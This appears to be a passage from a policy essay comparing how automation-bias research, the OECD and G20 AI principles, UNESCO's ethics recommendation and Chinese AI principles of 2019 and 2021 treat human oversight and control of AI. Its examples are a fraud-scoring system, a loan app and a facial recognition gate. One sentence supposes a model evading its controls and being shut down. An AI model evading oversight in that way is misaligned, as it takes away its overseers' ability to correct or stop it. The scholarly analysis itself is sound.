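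Most of Green's evidence concerns automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system and check less. Police in London who used live facial recognition believed its matches about three times as often as they were right. American judges, by contrast, often overruled software that recommended releasing a defendant, which raised detention rates, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Green also mentions a more encouraging case, in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

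A power to override can cause more mistakes than it corrects. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the hospital software is wrong about 4 of its 200 patients a day. A nurse corrects two of those four scores but also changes 5% of the scores that were right, which adds about ten mistakes. The hospital could meet the definition of human-in-the-loop without knowing it had this problem.

More recent experiments partly support Green. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, tested oversight by having 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI programmed to be fair, and others from a biased one. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the unit that ran the study, reports that the professionals were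 just as likely to follow the biased AI as the fair one, so they did not work as a filter against bias.

In an earlier account of the experiment, the EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that the overseers largely ignored the AI's advice, but they were no more likely to ignore bad advice than good. Designing the system to be fair did help, reducing gender bias but not eliminating it.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared how members of the American public and cadets at the West Point military academy responded to advice from an AI system. The public followed incorrect advice in 9.0% of cases (143) and the cadets in 3.9% (20), a statistically significant difference. Both rates are lower than Green's review might lead one to expect. But the experiment measured only one kind of automation bias, following wrong advice. It did not measure failure to act because the system raised no alarm, which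 is the more likely mistake with a patient the software has assigned to wait.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct its errors when doing so took extra work or when they viewed AI favourably. If a hospital required nurses to fill in a form each time they changed an AI's score, they would probably make fewer changes, including correct ones.

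The main reason to doubt the most pessimistic reading of these studies is their choice of participants. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine used paid online workers, who earned more by finishing quickly and had no stake in tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without automation bias used experts on tasks that fit their jobs. When experts did show the bias on realistic tasks, it was much weaker.

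So a triage nurse may well do better than an anonymous online worker, but experience doesn't guarantee it, as the results for the Italian and German professionals show. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

Green's critique also applies more to human-in-the-loop than to the other two forms, because he defines human oversight as human judgement at the moment when an algorithm produces a particular decision. His evidence is much less relevant to the monthly review of scores or to the director's decision not to use the software. His own proposal, which he calls institutional oversight, resembles a stricter and more public version of human-in-command. An agency would have to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and could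 not start using it until the public had reviewed and approved the justification.

### Designing and testing oversight

Defenders of oversight can accept nearly all of this evidence and reply that it shows what happens when organisations put a person next to a machine and hope for the best. On this view, oversight is a job that someone has to design, like any other. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats it as a problem of organisation first and of screens and buttons second. Its principles include:

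- *Role clarity.* The nurse knows that she may override the software.
- *Competence.* Her training includes cases in which the software is known to be wrong.
- *Authority.* Overriding doesn't hurt her career, for example by lowering her count of patients per hour.
- *Information.* When she decides, she can see how confident the software is, what drove the score, and where it tends to fail.

ALTAI covers training for overseers, though not specifically with known errors. It doesn't address their careers or how many patients they see per hour, although a nurse whose manager tracks that number has a good reason to approve every score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that giving people accurate expectations of a system's performance may help. People's early experience with a system strongly shapes how they use it later, so a nurse who sees the software fail in her first week may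 check it more carefully afterward.

Good oversight design has to overcome the difficulty that errors are rare and hard to spot, because organisations mostly use AI that is good at its task. The instructions for a workshop in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* stated this and added that, according to the evidence, people can't improve on the accuracy of such systems. The participants then had 20 minutes to check an autonomous system's corrections of exams. *Confirmation bias* (2025) studies the same difficulty with human judges who know that an AI is usually but not always right. Its aims include establishing baselines for measuring oversight methods and learning from the judges who do best.

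A hospital could run a simple version of such a test by mixing 50 old cases with known diagnoses into a training session, ten of them with a wrong score. It could count how many of the ten wrong scores each nurse corrects and how many of the 40 correct ones she wrongly changes, then repeat the test at the end of a night shift. If the nurse and the software together do worse than the software alone, the hospital should change her job or the software before it relies on her as a safeguard. Under the heading of human oversight, ALTAI asks whether overseers have had training, but not how many errors they catch.

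## The OECD principle and the international texts China accepted

Six weeks after the EU's expert group published its guidelines, the OECD's ministers adopted principles that deal with human control in part of one sentence. The G20 copied that sentence in June 2019 with China's agreement, so the sentence has much wider support than the EU text. In 2021 China also accepted a longer set of oversight clauses at UNESCO.

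### What the Recommendation commits governments to

An OECD recommendation is only a political commitment, whereas an OECD decision binds every member that doesn't abstain. Governments that adhere to this recommendation agree to "promote and implement" five principles for trustworthy AI, which also apply to companies and anyone else who builds or runs an AI system. They also agree to follow five policy recommendations, for example on funding research and preparing workers for changes in the labour market.

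In May 2018, an OECD committee decided to form the expert group, whose members came from governments, industry, civil society, trade unions, universities and the technical community. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, twice in Paris, once at MIT and once in Dubai. The committee then turned the group's output into a draft recommendation and approved it in mid-March, two months before the ministers adopted it.

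### "Capacity for human determination"

Principle 1.2 was called "Human-centred values and fairness" in 2019. Its first part calls on "AI actors" to respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including freedom, dignity and autonomy. The second part, 1.2(b), calls on them to put safeguards in place, "such as capacity for human determination". These safeguards should suit the context and match the state of the art.

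The Recommendation has a list of definitions, but human determination isn't on it. The natural reading is that a person makes the final decision.

Suppose a city uses software to look for housing benefit fraud and suspend payments. The software cuts off a man because he changed address twice in a year. With human determination, an official would look at his case and decide whether the payments should stop.

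The words "such as" make this optional. The city could test the software for bias once a year and argue that this was its safeguard, even if no official ever opened the man's file. The word "capacity" also weakens the clause, as "capability" weakens the EU group's definitions, because an official can have the power to decide without ever using it.

The first qualifier, on context, is reasonable, because a decision that leaves someone unable to pay rent probably needs an official's review and a music app's choice of song doesn't. But the principle doesn't specify who judges the context, so in practice the city judges it.

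The second qualifier excuses the city from safeguards that nobody yet knows how to build, such as a complete explanation of a very complex model. It also means that the city should keep up as methods improve, so a safeguard that was adequate in 2019 may no longer be.

It is hard to tell how much effect the clause has had. In a report on the Recommendation's first five years, the OECD (2024) found that adherents had made progress on principle 1.2. The report relies mainly on a survey in which governments describe their own AI policies. By January 2024, the survey had produced a database of 1,020 initiatives in 70 jurisdictions. The examples under principle 1.2 cover impact assessments, privacy, quality labels, bias and democratic values, but none is specifically a way for a person to make or change a decision.

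### Challenging an outcome

Principle 1.3, on transparency, would help the man more. It says AI actors should provide information that enables people adversely affected by a system "to challenge its outcome based on plain and easy-to-understand information" about the factors and logic behind it. The city should therefore tell him that his two changes of address raised his score. He could then respond, for example, that he left the first flat because his landlord sold it.

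The OECD principle includes a duty to supply the information a person needs to challenge a decision, though this is often described as a right to challenge it. If someone's payments are stopped, the principle doesn't oblige anyone to read his reply or restore the payments in the meantime. Those protections depend on national law. In Norway, for example, the OECD notes that public bodies must explain decisions about specific individuals, partly to support complaints and appeals.

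### What changed in 2024

The OECD's revisions of November 2023 and May 2024 changed several provisions that bear on human control.

| Topic | 2019 | Current text |
|---|---|---|
| Example of a safeguard | "capacity for human determination" | "capacity for human agency and oversight" |
| Risks that 1.2(b) mentions | None | Use outside the intended purpose; intentional and unintentional misuse |
| What people can challenge | The system's "outcome" | The system's "output" |
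| Plain information about factors and logic | To support a challenge | To support understanding, "where feasible and useful" |
| Stopping a system | No clause | Mechanisms to override, repair or decommission it |
| Objectives in the definition of an AI system | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" |

"Human agency and oversight" is also the title of the EU expert group's first requirement. The OECD report to ministers proposed human agency and oversight as a safeguard against misuse. AI systems are adaptable, so people can turn them to tasks that their designers never planned for, and malicious users can exploit them for cyberattacks or disinformation. The report didn't explain why "determination" was removed.

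The new phrase does address misuse better. If the police used the city's benefit-fraud scores to choose which homes to search, an official who reviews claims one by one wouldn't notice, but someone who oversees the whole system might.

The drawback is that oversight doesn't necessarily put a person in charge of the decision. A manager who checks the software's error rate once a month is exercising oversight, even though the software alone decides to cut off the man's rent money. The 2019 wording at least mentioned a person deciding, though it gave human determination only as an example.

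The other main change is clause 1.4(b), which calls for mechanisms, as appropriate, to ensure that people can safely override, repair or decommission AI systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour". The OECD attributed this change to concern about humans losing control of AI, a major topic at the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom convened in November 2023.

That is a more dramatic reason than the OECD usually gives. *Evolving with innovation*, a post on the OECD's policy site, presents the principles as a response to tangible risks such as misuse and privacy violations "rather than hypothetical scenarios". The clause is broad enough to cover both kinds of risk. The city could use it to justify switching off faulty fraud software, and a laboratory could use it to justify shutting down a model that was evading its controls.

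"Safely" is a useful addition to the wording the report had proposed. If the fraud software also runs the payment system, switching it off could leave all 40,000 people without their money.

But the clause doesn't specify who should be able to stop the system. The OECD's background note describes the aim as overriding, repair or decommissioning "by human interaction", but those words are not in the clause. On a literal reading, an automatic cut-off that no person can operate would satisfy it.

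The changes to principle 1.3 are mixed for the man. He should still get information that lets him challenge the system, with no exception for feasibility. But the promise of a plain explanation is now in the provision on understanding, and it applies only where it is "feasible and useful". Giardini and Fritz (2024), in *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles*, reverse the direction of both this move and the change from "outcome" to "output". The table follows the official texts.

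"Output" may also be narrower than "outcome". The software's output is a fraud score, while the outcome is that the man can't pay his rent.

### How China came to accept the OECD's words

China has not adhered to the OECD Recommendation. At the end of 2023 the adherents were the OECD's 38 members and eight other countries: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine.

When the G20's ministers met in Tsukuba in June 2019, it wasn't clear whether they would agree on AI. The Japan Times reported on the first day that attention was on whether they could accept the OECD's principles, and noted that China and Russia had not signed them.

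They agreed on 9 June. In the annex to their statement (G20, 2019), principles 1.2 and 1.3 match the OECD's 2019 text almost word for word, apart from American spellings such as "human-centered". China therefore accepted "capacity for human determination" and the duty to help people challenge an outcome 18 days after the OECD adopted them. This acceptance didn't cover the clause on overriding and decommissioning, which the OECD added five years later.

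At the start of the annex, the G20 "supports" the principles in the OECD text but only "takes note of" its policy recommendations. In diplomatic language, taking note of something usually means neither approving nor rejecting it.

Human determination is among the principles, so it has the stronger verb. The recommendations cover what governments should do, such as reviewing their regulations and working together on technical standards. The G20 governments thus supported duties for everyone who builds or runs AI but were more careful about duties specific to governments. The annex also leaves out the OECD's definitions and its system of reporting on implementation.

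In the G20 statement, the ministers described their approach to AI as "guided by" the principles. Three weeks later, the G20's leaders met in Osaka and said they "welcome" the principles, according to the declaration in "The World and Japan" Database (2019). The leaders also called the principles non-binding.

### UNESCO's clauses on oversight

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which its member states adopted on 23 November 2021, is far more detailed. One of its ten principles, "Human oversight and determination", is two paragraphs long.

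The first is mainly about responsibility. Member states should make sure that people can always trace ethical and legal responsibility for an AI system to a person or an existing legal entity. Oversight therefore refers "not only to individual human oversight, but to inclusive public oversight, as appropriate." This would help the man find out who is responsible for the fraud software, but that person may not be able to restore his payments.

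The second paragraph states that people will sometimes rely on AI because it works well, but that "the decision to cede control in limited contexts remains that of humans". It adds that an AI system can never replace ultimate human responsibility, and ends, "As a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems."

"As a rule" allows exceptions, and some are sensible. A car's automatic emergency brake may make a life-and-death decision, and it would be useless if it had to wait for a person's approval. But the paragraph provides no test for exceptions, so a government could also claim one for software that chose which of two heart attack patients got the last ambulance.

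An earlier paragraph, on proportionality, contains the firmer statement that "final human determination should apply" where a decision may involve life and death, or has effects that are irreversible or hard to reverse. This could help the man if losing his benefit meant losing his home, since an eviction is hard to undo.

Several other provisions of the UNESCO text give people specific powers or protections:

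- *Correction.* People should have the option of making their case to a designated member of staff who can "review and correct the decision". The man would have someone to write to, with the power to restore his payments.
- *Medicine.* Humans should always make the final decision on diagnosis and treatment, though AI can assist them.
- *Refusal.* Users should be able to tell whether they are dealing with a living being or a machine that imitates one, and to "effectively refuse such interaction and request human intervention." China's Ethical Norms, issued two months earlier, also include a right to stop a system.
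- *Legal personality.* States should not make AI systems legal persons. Otherwise a company might argue that its software, and not the company, was liable for a mistake.

The last of these caused some debate. According to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), there was a strong consensus to keep it in order to uphold human oversight and determination. Japan commented that states should leave the question open, because there was no international consensus on it and the issue might matter in future.

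### China's part in the UNESCO text

China took part in every stage of UNESCO's work on its AI ethics recommendation. Zeng Yi, who had led the drafting of the Beijing principles, was one of the 24 independent experts who wrote the first draft in 2020. He later joined the negotiations between governments as a representative of China, according to *Supporting the Implementation of UNESCO Recommendation on AI Ethics* (2022) by the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which he directs.

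Japan's communications ministry (総務省) recorded in *UNESCOのAI倫理勧告* (2022) that Russia, China and others raised further technical amendments at the final conference in November 2021, but not what China wanted to change. The conference adopted the text without substantive changes. Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation* names China among the 193 member states that adopted it unanimously.

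The United States was not a member of UNESCO at the time and attended the negotiations only as an observer. It adheres to the OECD text, but China does not. The G20 clause is short but important, because it is the only one of the three texts that both countries had accepted by the end of 2021.

### What signing proves

At a minimum, China's acceptance shows that its government was willing to support these words in public. Other governments, and Chinese citizens and researchers, can quote them back to it. China's acceptance also rules out the simplest account of a divide, in which Western countries want people to make the final decision and China rejects the idea.

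The UNESCO negotiations make this evidence a little stronger, because governments did object to wording they disliked. They submitted more than 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs and spent over 40 hours on them in one round of talks. Russia objected to the term "gender diversity", and Iran wanted the text to mention unilateral coercive measures (roughly, sanctions). UNESCO's rapporteur attributed no reservation to China by name and recorded no dispute over the two oversight paragraphs.

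However, China's silence is weak evidence of enthusiasm. The chair had asked governments to raise only points of high importance, and the rapporteur often attributed objections to "some Member States" without naming them. China may have strongly supported the oversight paragraphs, or it may have thought they would place no burden on it.

There is good reason to suspect the second. At Russia's request, the negotiators added that states would apply the text "on a voluntary basis". When Russia and Iran asked for a reference to domestic legislation in the paragraph on open data, a large majority refused, partly because the text was non-binding. The negotiators later agreed, for the same reason, not to weaken the language on business too much. So the lack of legal force helped keep the stronger wording in the text.

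The paragraph on proportionality also rules out using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) noted that the member states include countries known to use AI for such surveillance. If governments could accept that provision without changing what they do, they could do the same with the provisions on human oversight.

Because the OECD principles are voluntary, citizens can't use the text to force a government to act if it does nothing. The OECD post argues that countries with different cultures and economies need room to adapt the principles at a manageable pace, and that adopting them is still a strong commitment. This is plausible for a government that already intends to act.

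Governments can also sign the same text and mean different things by it. The G20 text commits AI actors to respect "democratic values", and the OECD's secretary-general, Ángel Gurría, told the leaders in Osaka that they were affirming AI that "respects ethical and democratic values". China is a one-party state, but its government calls the system democratic, so it could support the phrase without accepting what Gurría probably meant by it.

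"Human determination" is just as open to interpretation. One government might think it requires an official to review the man's case before his payments stop. Another might think it is enough that officials chose to buy the software and can replace it. Both governments could support the G20 clause in good faith, but only the first would give the man a chance to keep his benefit.

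## China's principle sets of 2019

Two Chinese sets of AI principles from 2019 treat control mainly as controllability (可控), a quality that developers should build into a system and keep improving. They are the Beijing AI Principles of 25 May and the eight principles that an expert committee under China's science ministry published on 17 June. Neither contains a phrase like the G20's "capacity for human determination", which China accepted on 9 June.

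The order of events shouldn't be given much weight. According to New America, China's science minister had mentioned in May that the committee was drafting principles, so much of the work probably came before the G20 meeting.

To see what the clauses would do, suppose the owner of a noodle shop applies for a loan through an app. The lender's software rejects her application because the shop had no income for two months last year, when she had closed it to repair the kitchen after a fire.

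### The Beijing AI Principles

Zeng Yi led the drafting of 15 principles: seven on research and development, three on use and five on governance. The endorsers included Peking University, Tsinghua University and an industry alliance that, according to Xinhua, involved Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent.

Some sources give 28 May as the release date, probably because the text went online then. *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (Wu, Huang and Gong, 2020) cites the Beijing academy's web page with that date.

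Zeng told Xinhua that the principles showed a willingness to create a dialogue with other countries, and the drafters' side issued an English version, which seems to be a fair guide to the Chinese text. *Beijing's AI Principles* (greentfrapp, 2019), a set of blog notes based on the Chinese original, found no significant difference between the two apart from some mistranslations. This is thin evidence, but nothing in Xinhua's summary contradicts it.

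Five of the principles bear on control.

*For Humanity* calls on researchers and developers to serve humanity and conform to human values. It adds that "Human privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy, and rights should be sufficiently respected." Xinhua uses "independence" instead of "autonomy", probably because the Chinese word is 自主 (*zizhu*), which can mean either.

The EU's expert group had based its requirement for human oversight on autonomy. The Beijing text lists autonomy among other values but attaches no power to it. The shop owner could argue that the lender should respect her autonomy, but the principle gives her no way to have anyone reconsider the refusal.

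*Control Risks* calls for continuous efforts to improve "the maturity, robustness, reliability, and controllability of AI systems" to keep the data, the system and its surroundings safe. It treats controllability as an engineering quality, much like reliability.

Under *Use Wisely and Properly*, the people who operate a system should have the knowledge and ability "to make the system operate according to its design", and should understand its effects well enough to avoid misuse. The principle doesn't mention departing from the design when it gives a bad result. When the loan software refuses the shop owner, it is operating according to its design, and a loan officer with this training would be running it correctly.

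*Informed-consent* includes a mechanism for revoking data and services. This is the clause that comes closest to giving an individual some control.

*Long-term Planning* encourages research on the risks of superintelligence and of artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human breadth). It also suggests considering "strategic designs" to ensure that AI always benefits society and nature. This wording is much weaker than the Asilomar principle on self-improving AI, but the Beijing principles mention superintelligence in the main text, while the EU guidelines give examples of long-term concerns only in a footnote.

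Zeng has since become more worried about it. In an interview with a People's Daily commentator, excerpted in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he said that people probably couldn't understand many of a superintelligence's thoughts and actions, which would make it "less controllable". He expected today's method of training AI on human feedback to fail for such a system. He hoped AI could develop its own moral intuition, empathy and altruism, and thought it better to slow down than to rush into something irreversible.

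An interview from 2026 shows a limit of the Beijing principles. Under them, developers should keep improving controllability, but the principles include no instruction for what to do if developers can't improve it enough. The interview isn't enough to establish what the drafters meant in 2019.

### The committee and its eight principles

The National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee had more official standing than the Beijing academy. Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University, chaired it. The other members were Li Renhan of Shanghai University, Huang Tiejun of Peking University, Gao Qiqi of the East China University of Political Science and Law, Zhou Bowen of the online retailer JD.com, Yin Qi of the facial recognition company Megvii, and Zeng Yi. No member came from a consumer organisation or a trade union.

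People outside the drafting committee had some say in the Chinese text, *新一代人工智能治理原则* (国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会, 2019). An accompanying notice describes the drafting, which was the committee's main task for the year. The committee collected suggestions online, held repeated discussions among experts and asked various parties for comments. The investor Kai-Fu Lee reportedly sent written recommendations to its first meeting. The notice claims a broad consensus but doesn't give the number of comments or explain what they changed, so it's hard to tell how much the public influenced the result.

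Zhang (2019) reported in *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications* that experts expected the text to guide both scientists and lawmakers. Xue's examples of the problems included data privacy and deepfakes, which are convincing fake videos made with AI. Zeng pointed out that many engineers are not trained to judge the long-term social effects of their work, and called education the key to putting the principles into practice.

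The first principle, on harmony and friendliness, says AI should conform to human values and "promote human-machine harmony" (人机和谐). Harmony has Confucian and political associations in China, but the term gives lenders little guidance, because people and machines can work in harmony whether a loan officer reviews each refusal or there is no loan officer at all.

The fifth principle, "Secure/safe and controllable" (安全可控), is the main one on control. AI systems should continuously improve their transparency, explainability, reliability and controllability, and gradually become auditable, supervisable, traceable and trustworthy. It also calls for the ability to assess and control the safety of AI.

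The sixth principle is shared responsibility. Developers, users and others should obey the law and ethical norms, and there should be a mechanism for holding them accountable. People also have a right to know (知情权) about possible risks and effects. If the lender followed this principle, the shop owner could learn that software helps decide on loans and might make mistakes, but not necessarily why her loan was refused.

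The sixth principle also calls for clear responsibilities for developers, users and 受用者, roughly "recipients". If recipients include the shop owner, the principle gives her responsibilities as well as information, but no say in the decision.

The committee's eighth principle, on agile governance, is its counterpart to the Beijing text's Long-term Planning principle. It calls for finding and resolving risks promptly and for continued research on the potential risks of more advanced future AI, though it doesn't mention superintelligence by name. Both texts call for study and foresight, but neither sets a condition under which developers should stop.

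### What the translations change

The two English versions of the Governance Principles in common use are New America's translation and China Daily's version, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences also carries. The two versions differ on several words that matter for human control.

| Chinese | Close to the literal sense | New America | Chinese Academy of Sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 人类权益 | People's rights and interests | "human rights" | "human rights" |
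| 可监督 | Can be supervised | "supervisability" | "easier to audit and monitor" |
| 管控能力 | Capability to manage and control | "management capabilities" | "control capacities" |
| 人类知情权 | Humans' right to know | "the human right to know" | Users and other stakeholders "should be informed" |
| 有利于人类 | Beneficial to humanity | "beneficial to society" | "beneficial for human society" |

The first row shows the largest difference. Both English versions commit to respecting human rights, but the committee wrote 权益 in Chinese instead of 人权, the usual term for human rights. In the second principle, both versions translate 权益 as "rights and interests". That phrase covers the ordinary entitlements of a customer or an employee and, unlike the English term "human rights", doesn't clearly refer to international human rights law.

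The difference in the third row affects how strong the fifth principle looks. New America's readers see a call for better management, while readers of the other version see a call for control. The Chinese word combines the two. This is the closest the committee came to a power over AI systems, because someone must hold the capability to control them. But the sentence has no subject, so the holder could be the lender, a regulator or the company that wrote the software.

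China Daily's version also says that people should receive information about risks "in advance", but those words aren't in the Chinese. Advance notice would help the shop owner decide whether to apply to a different lender.

### A quality of the system

The character 可 works much like the English ending "-able" and is common in Chinese writing on AI. Under the fifth principle, systems should gradually achieve four qualities, and the Chinese terms for all four begin with 可. Wu and colleagues report that the technology company Tencent announced four principles of the same form in 2018: available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable. Such words leave open who can act on the system and whether they have to.

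The grammatical subject of the fifth principle is "AI systems", so read literally, it means the systems should improve their own controllability. In practice, developers would have to do this, and the principle includes no role for a loan officer or an applicant.

One could object that the distinction is too fine, because a controllable system must have controls that somebody is able to use. A loan officer's right to overturn a refusal is of little use if the software locks the application as soon as it produces a decision. So every form of human oversight needs the work that developers do on controllability.

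The Chinese principles have some substance, but they ask developers only to improve controllability and to gradually achieve other qualities, such as auditability. They set no minimum. A lender could therefore use software that nobody can audit and respond to any complaint by saying it was working on the problem.

Many AI systems could not have met a strict duty to be fully auditable, which was a technical reason for caution. In 2020, Wu and colleagues, who include the committee member Huang Tiejun, reviewed the methods for checking AI and found most of them immature. Testing can't cover every possible input. Mathematical verification could in theory, but verifying even simple properties of a neural network is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an efficient general method. Existing methods could not yet handle large modern systems.

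The committee could still have included human intervention. A lender, for example, doesn't need a mathematical proof to let an employee read a shop owner's explanation and approve her loan.

The same article describes who would use the new methods, and this is probably the best available guide to what one committee member had in mind:

- People affected by a decision have a right to know and understand the reasoning behind it.
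- Engineers test the system, diagnose its faults and correct them.
- Managers check the development process and reduce ethical and quality risks.
- Government auditors trace how the system developed and collect evidence after an accident or in a legal case.

This division of labour gives the shop owner more than the principles themselves do, because she would learn about the two months without income. The engineers might then discover that the software treats every temporarily closed business as a failing one. The article describes a development cycle in which engineers keep checking a system after its release and, if it breaches ethical constraints, improve the model and begin the cycle again. But it describes no step at which someone suspends the software in the meantime or reverses its earlier decisions, so her loan would still depend on whether the lender chose to look at her application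 again.

Li Renhan, another committee member, seems to have seen control mainly as the job of regulators. He told Zhang that AI "is not as uncontrollable or mystical as some people think" and that regulation and supervision should steer it while leaving room for growth. A single remark to a newspaper can't establish what the seven members agreed on.

The committee added explicit powers for people in its Ethical Norms of 2021. According to their preamble, the norms refine and implement the 2019 principles (国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会, *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布*, 2024). The Chinese government still used the older formula in 2023, when its Global AI Governance Initiative called for continuously improving the safety, reliability, controllability and fairness of AI technology (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *全球人工智能治理倡议*).

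### Revocation and the right to choose

Two clauses seem to contradict the claim that the 2019 texts give nobody a power over AI systems.

The first is in the Beijing principle on informed consent, which calls for "reasonable data and service revocation mechanisms" so that users' rights and interests don't suffer when "unexpected circumstances occur". If the shop owner discovers that the loan app has been copying her phone contacts, she could use such a mechanism to withdraw her data and perhaps to end the service.

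The clause on revoking a service gives a real power to users rather than developers, and it is more definite than anything else in the Beijing text. But it is unclear what revoking a service means. It may mean that the user stops using the service, or that the provider withdraws it, as a carmaker recalls a model with faulty brakes. The second reading would come close to a duty to stop a harmful system, but the clause doesn't specify who would make that decision.

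Revocation also doesn't help her when she needs it most, after the lender has refused her. If she withdraws her data then, the lender knows less about her and she still has no loan. She needs someone to correct the decision, but the clause only helps her leave. It doesn't help someone who never signed up, such as a friend in her contacts, unless the friend also counts as a user.

The second clause is in the committee's fourth principle, which calls for full protection of "the individual's right to know and right to choose" (知情权和选择权). On its own, the right to choose could be read as allowing the shop owner to insist that a person assess her application, because the sentence does not limit what people may choose.

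The context makes that reading unlikely. The sentence comes under the heading "Respect privacy" and begins with personal privacy. The rest of the principle is about collecting, storing, processing and using personal information, and about letting people revoke their permission for it. The natural meaning is that she can choose whether the lender uses her data. For example, she might agree to share her shop's accounts but not her location.

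Withholding data can indirectly affect the system's decision, since the software can't count a loan applicant's late-night movements against her if it has no data on them. But the principle doesn't stop the lender from rejecting everyone who withholds data.

The 2019 texts give people some control over their own data, and the Beijing text also gives them some control over whether they keep using a service. Neither text gives an identified person the power to change an AI system's decision or shut the system down.

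### The industry pledge

A third Chinese text from the same weeks went further. On 31 May 2019 the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance published a draft "joint pledge" on self-discipline and invited comments until the end of June. A group of institutions led by a research academy of China's industry ministry had founded this alliance in 2017, and it is separate from the one that endorsed the Beijing principles. New America describes it as apparently "pseudo-official". It had more than 250 regular members, and its 29 vice-chairs included Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei.

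Article 5 of the pledge has the same heading as the committee's fifth principle, 安全可控, and begins similarly, with robustness and risk assessment. It then adds that the system must be able to be "supervised and promptly taken over by humans" to avoid harm from a loss of control.

This clause is an exception to the pattern. A takeover is a specific human act, and "promptly" means that it has to work while the system is running. The clause also shows that human intervention was a familiar idea in Chinese discussions of 可控 in 2019, so the other two texts could have included it under the same heading.

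The pledge still requires only that the system allow humans to take over. It doesn't specify which humans, or oblige a company to have anyone ready. The lender could build a switch that lets staff decide on loans themselves, leave it off for years, and still comply.

Other articles make the pledge somewhat more practical than the official principles. Members would carry out ethical reviews, make qualities such as controllability easier to measure, and make it possible to identify promptly who is responsible for harm. If the alliance had agreed on a measure of controllability, a lender would need evidence to claim it was making improvements.

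The text was a draft, and New America noted that it was unclear whether all members would sign a final version. The companies would also have supervised themselves, apart from a general promise to accept "society's supervision".

### The Shanghai guidelines

The last of the 2019 texts, the *WAIC Artificial Intelligence Security and Rule of Law Guidelines (2019)*, came from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 30 August. The guidelines have no named authors and apparently appeared only in Chinese, as an image in an online news article. They propose what the law should do, so they have less official weight than the committee's principles, but they are more specific about institutions.

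They state that systems that keep learning are increasingly difficult even for their developers to explain, and that this "black box" tendency "will lead to a loss of control over technology". They propose testing important applications, requiring developers by law to design explainable systems, and setting up supervision at several levels. Governments would regulate AI products, while companies and the industry would run their own supervision systems and cooperate with the government.

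The term 可控 ("controllable") does not specify who controls algorithms, but under this arrangement the state and companies would. The shop owner would have no role, except that a regulator might one day examine the software that refused her.

The guidelines are also clearer about responsibility than the two main texts. They treat AI products as "tools" that can't be legal persons, at least in what they call the current age of weak AI. Designers, producers, operators and users would share liability according to their degree of fault. If nobody could have foreseen the danger because of the limits of the technology, insurance or a similar mechanism would spread the cost.

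Liability of this kind gives companies a reason to keep control of their systems, since they can't blame the software. But it applies after the damage is done and depends on fault. To benefit from it, the shop owner would have to show that the refusal infringed her rights and that someone was at fault, but a lender is normally free to refuse a loan.

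## China's Ethical Norms of 2021

In 2021, the Chinese committee that had issued the Governance Principles in 2019 issued a longer text, the Ethical Norms. Unlike the Principles, the Norms let humans refuse an AI service, stop using it, and halt the system behind it. These powers come under the heading "controllable and trustworthy" (可控可信), so the committee kept its 2019 language about controllability and added to it.

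To see how the powers would work, suppose a housing compound with 3,000 residents replaces its key cards with a facial recognition gate. A technology firm supplied the system and a property company runs it. After a resident, a retired teacher, has jaw surgery, the gate stops recognising her.

### Who issued the norms and whom they cover

The committee (国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会) released the norms in September 2021 at the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing. Xue Lan, the committee's chair, said in an interview on the website of Tsinghua University's Schwarzman College that he thought the forum would give the norms the widest audience. He warned that if people ignore the small problems of a new technology, these can build up until all of society opposes it. He expected the norms to guide government departments as well as companies.

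The norms apply to people and organisations that carry out any of four activities:

- *Management* includes strategy, laws, technical standards, the allocation of resources, and supervision.
- *Research and development* includes scientific research and the development of technology and products.
- *Supply* means producing, running and selling AI products and services.
- *Use* means buying, consuming and operating them.

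One organisation can fall under several of these categories. The property company bought the gate, which counts as use, but it also runs the gate as a service for residents, which may make it a supplier. It would then have a supplier's duties to offer a way to opt out and to help in an emergency.

Article 3 contains six basic requirements for everyone, and Articles 5 to 22 add 18 specific ones for the four activities. The norms include no penalties. The committee interprets the norms and guides their implementation, and government departments, companies, universities and others may write more detailed versions.

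Under Article 25, the norms took effect on the day they were published. However, their entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), labels them "proposed" and "not yet enacted", which could lead readers to expect a final version. The entry also describes them as applying primarily to the private sector, but the first activity on the committee's list is management, which consists mostly of government work.

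### Article 3(4), power by power

Article 3(4) has five parts. The first is that humans should have 充分自主决策权, roughly "full power to make their own decisions". This is the broadest and least definite part because it doesn't specify which decisions. A company could argue that the property company director's decision to buy the gate is enough because she is human, even though the teacher made no decision.

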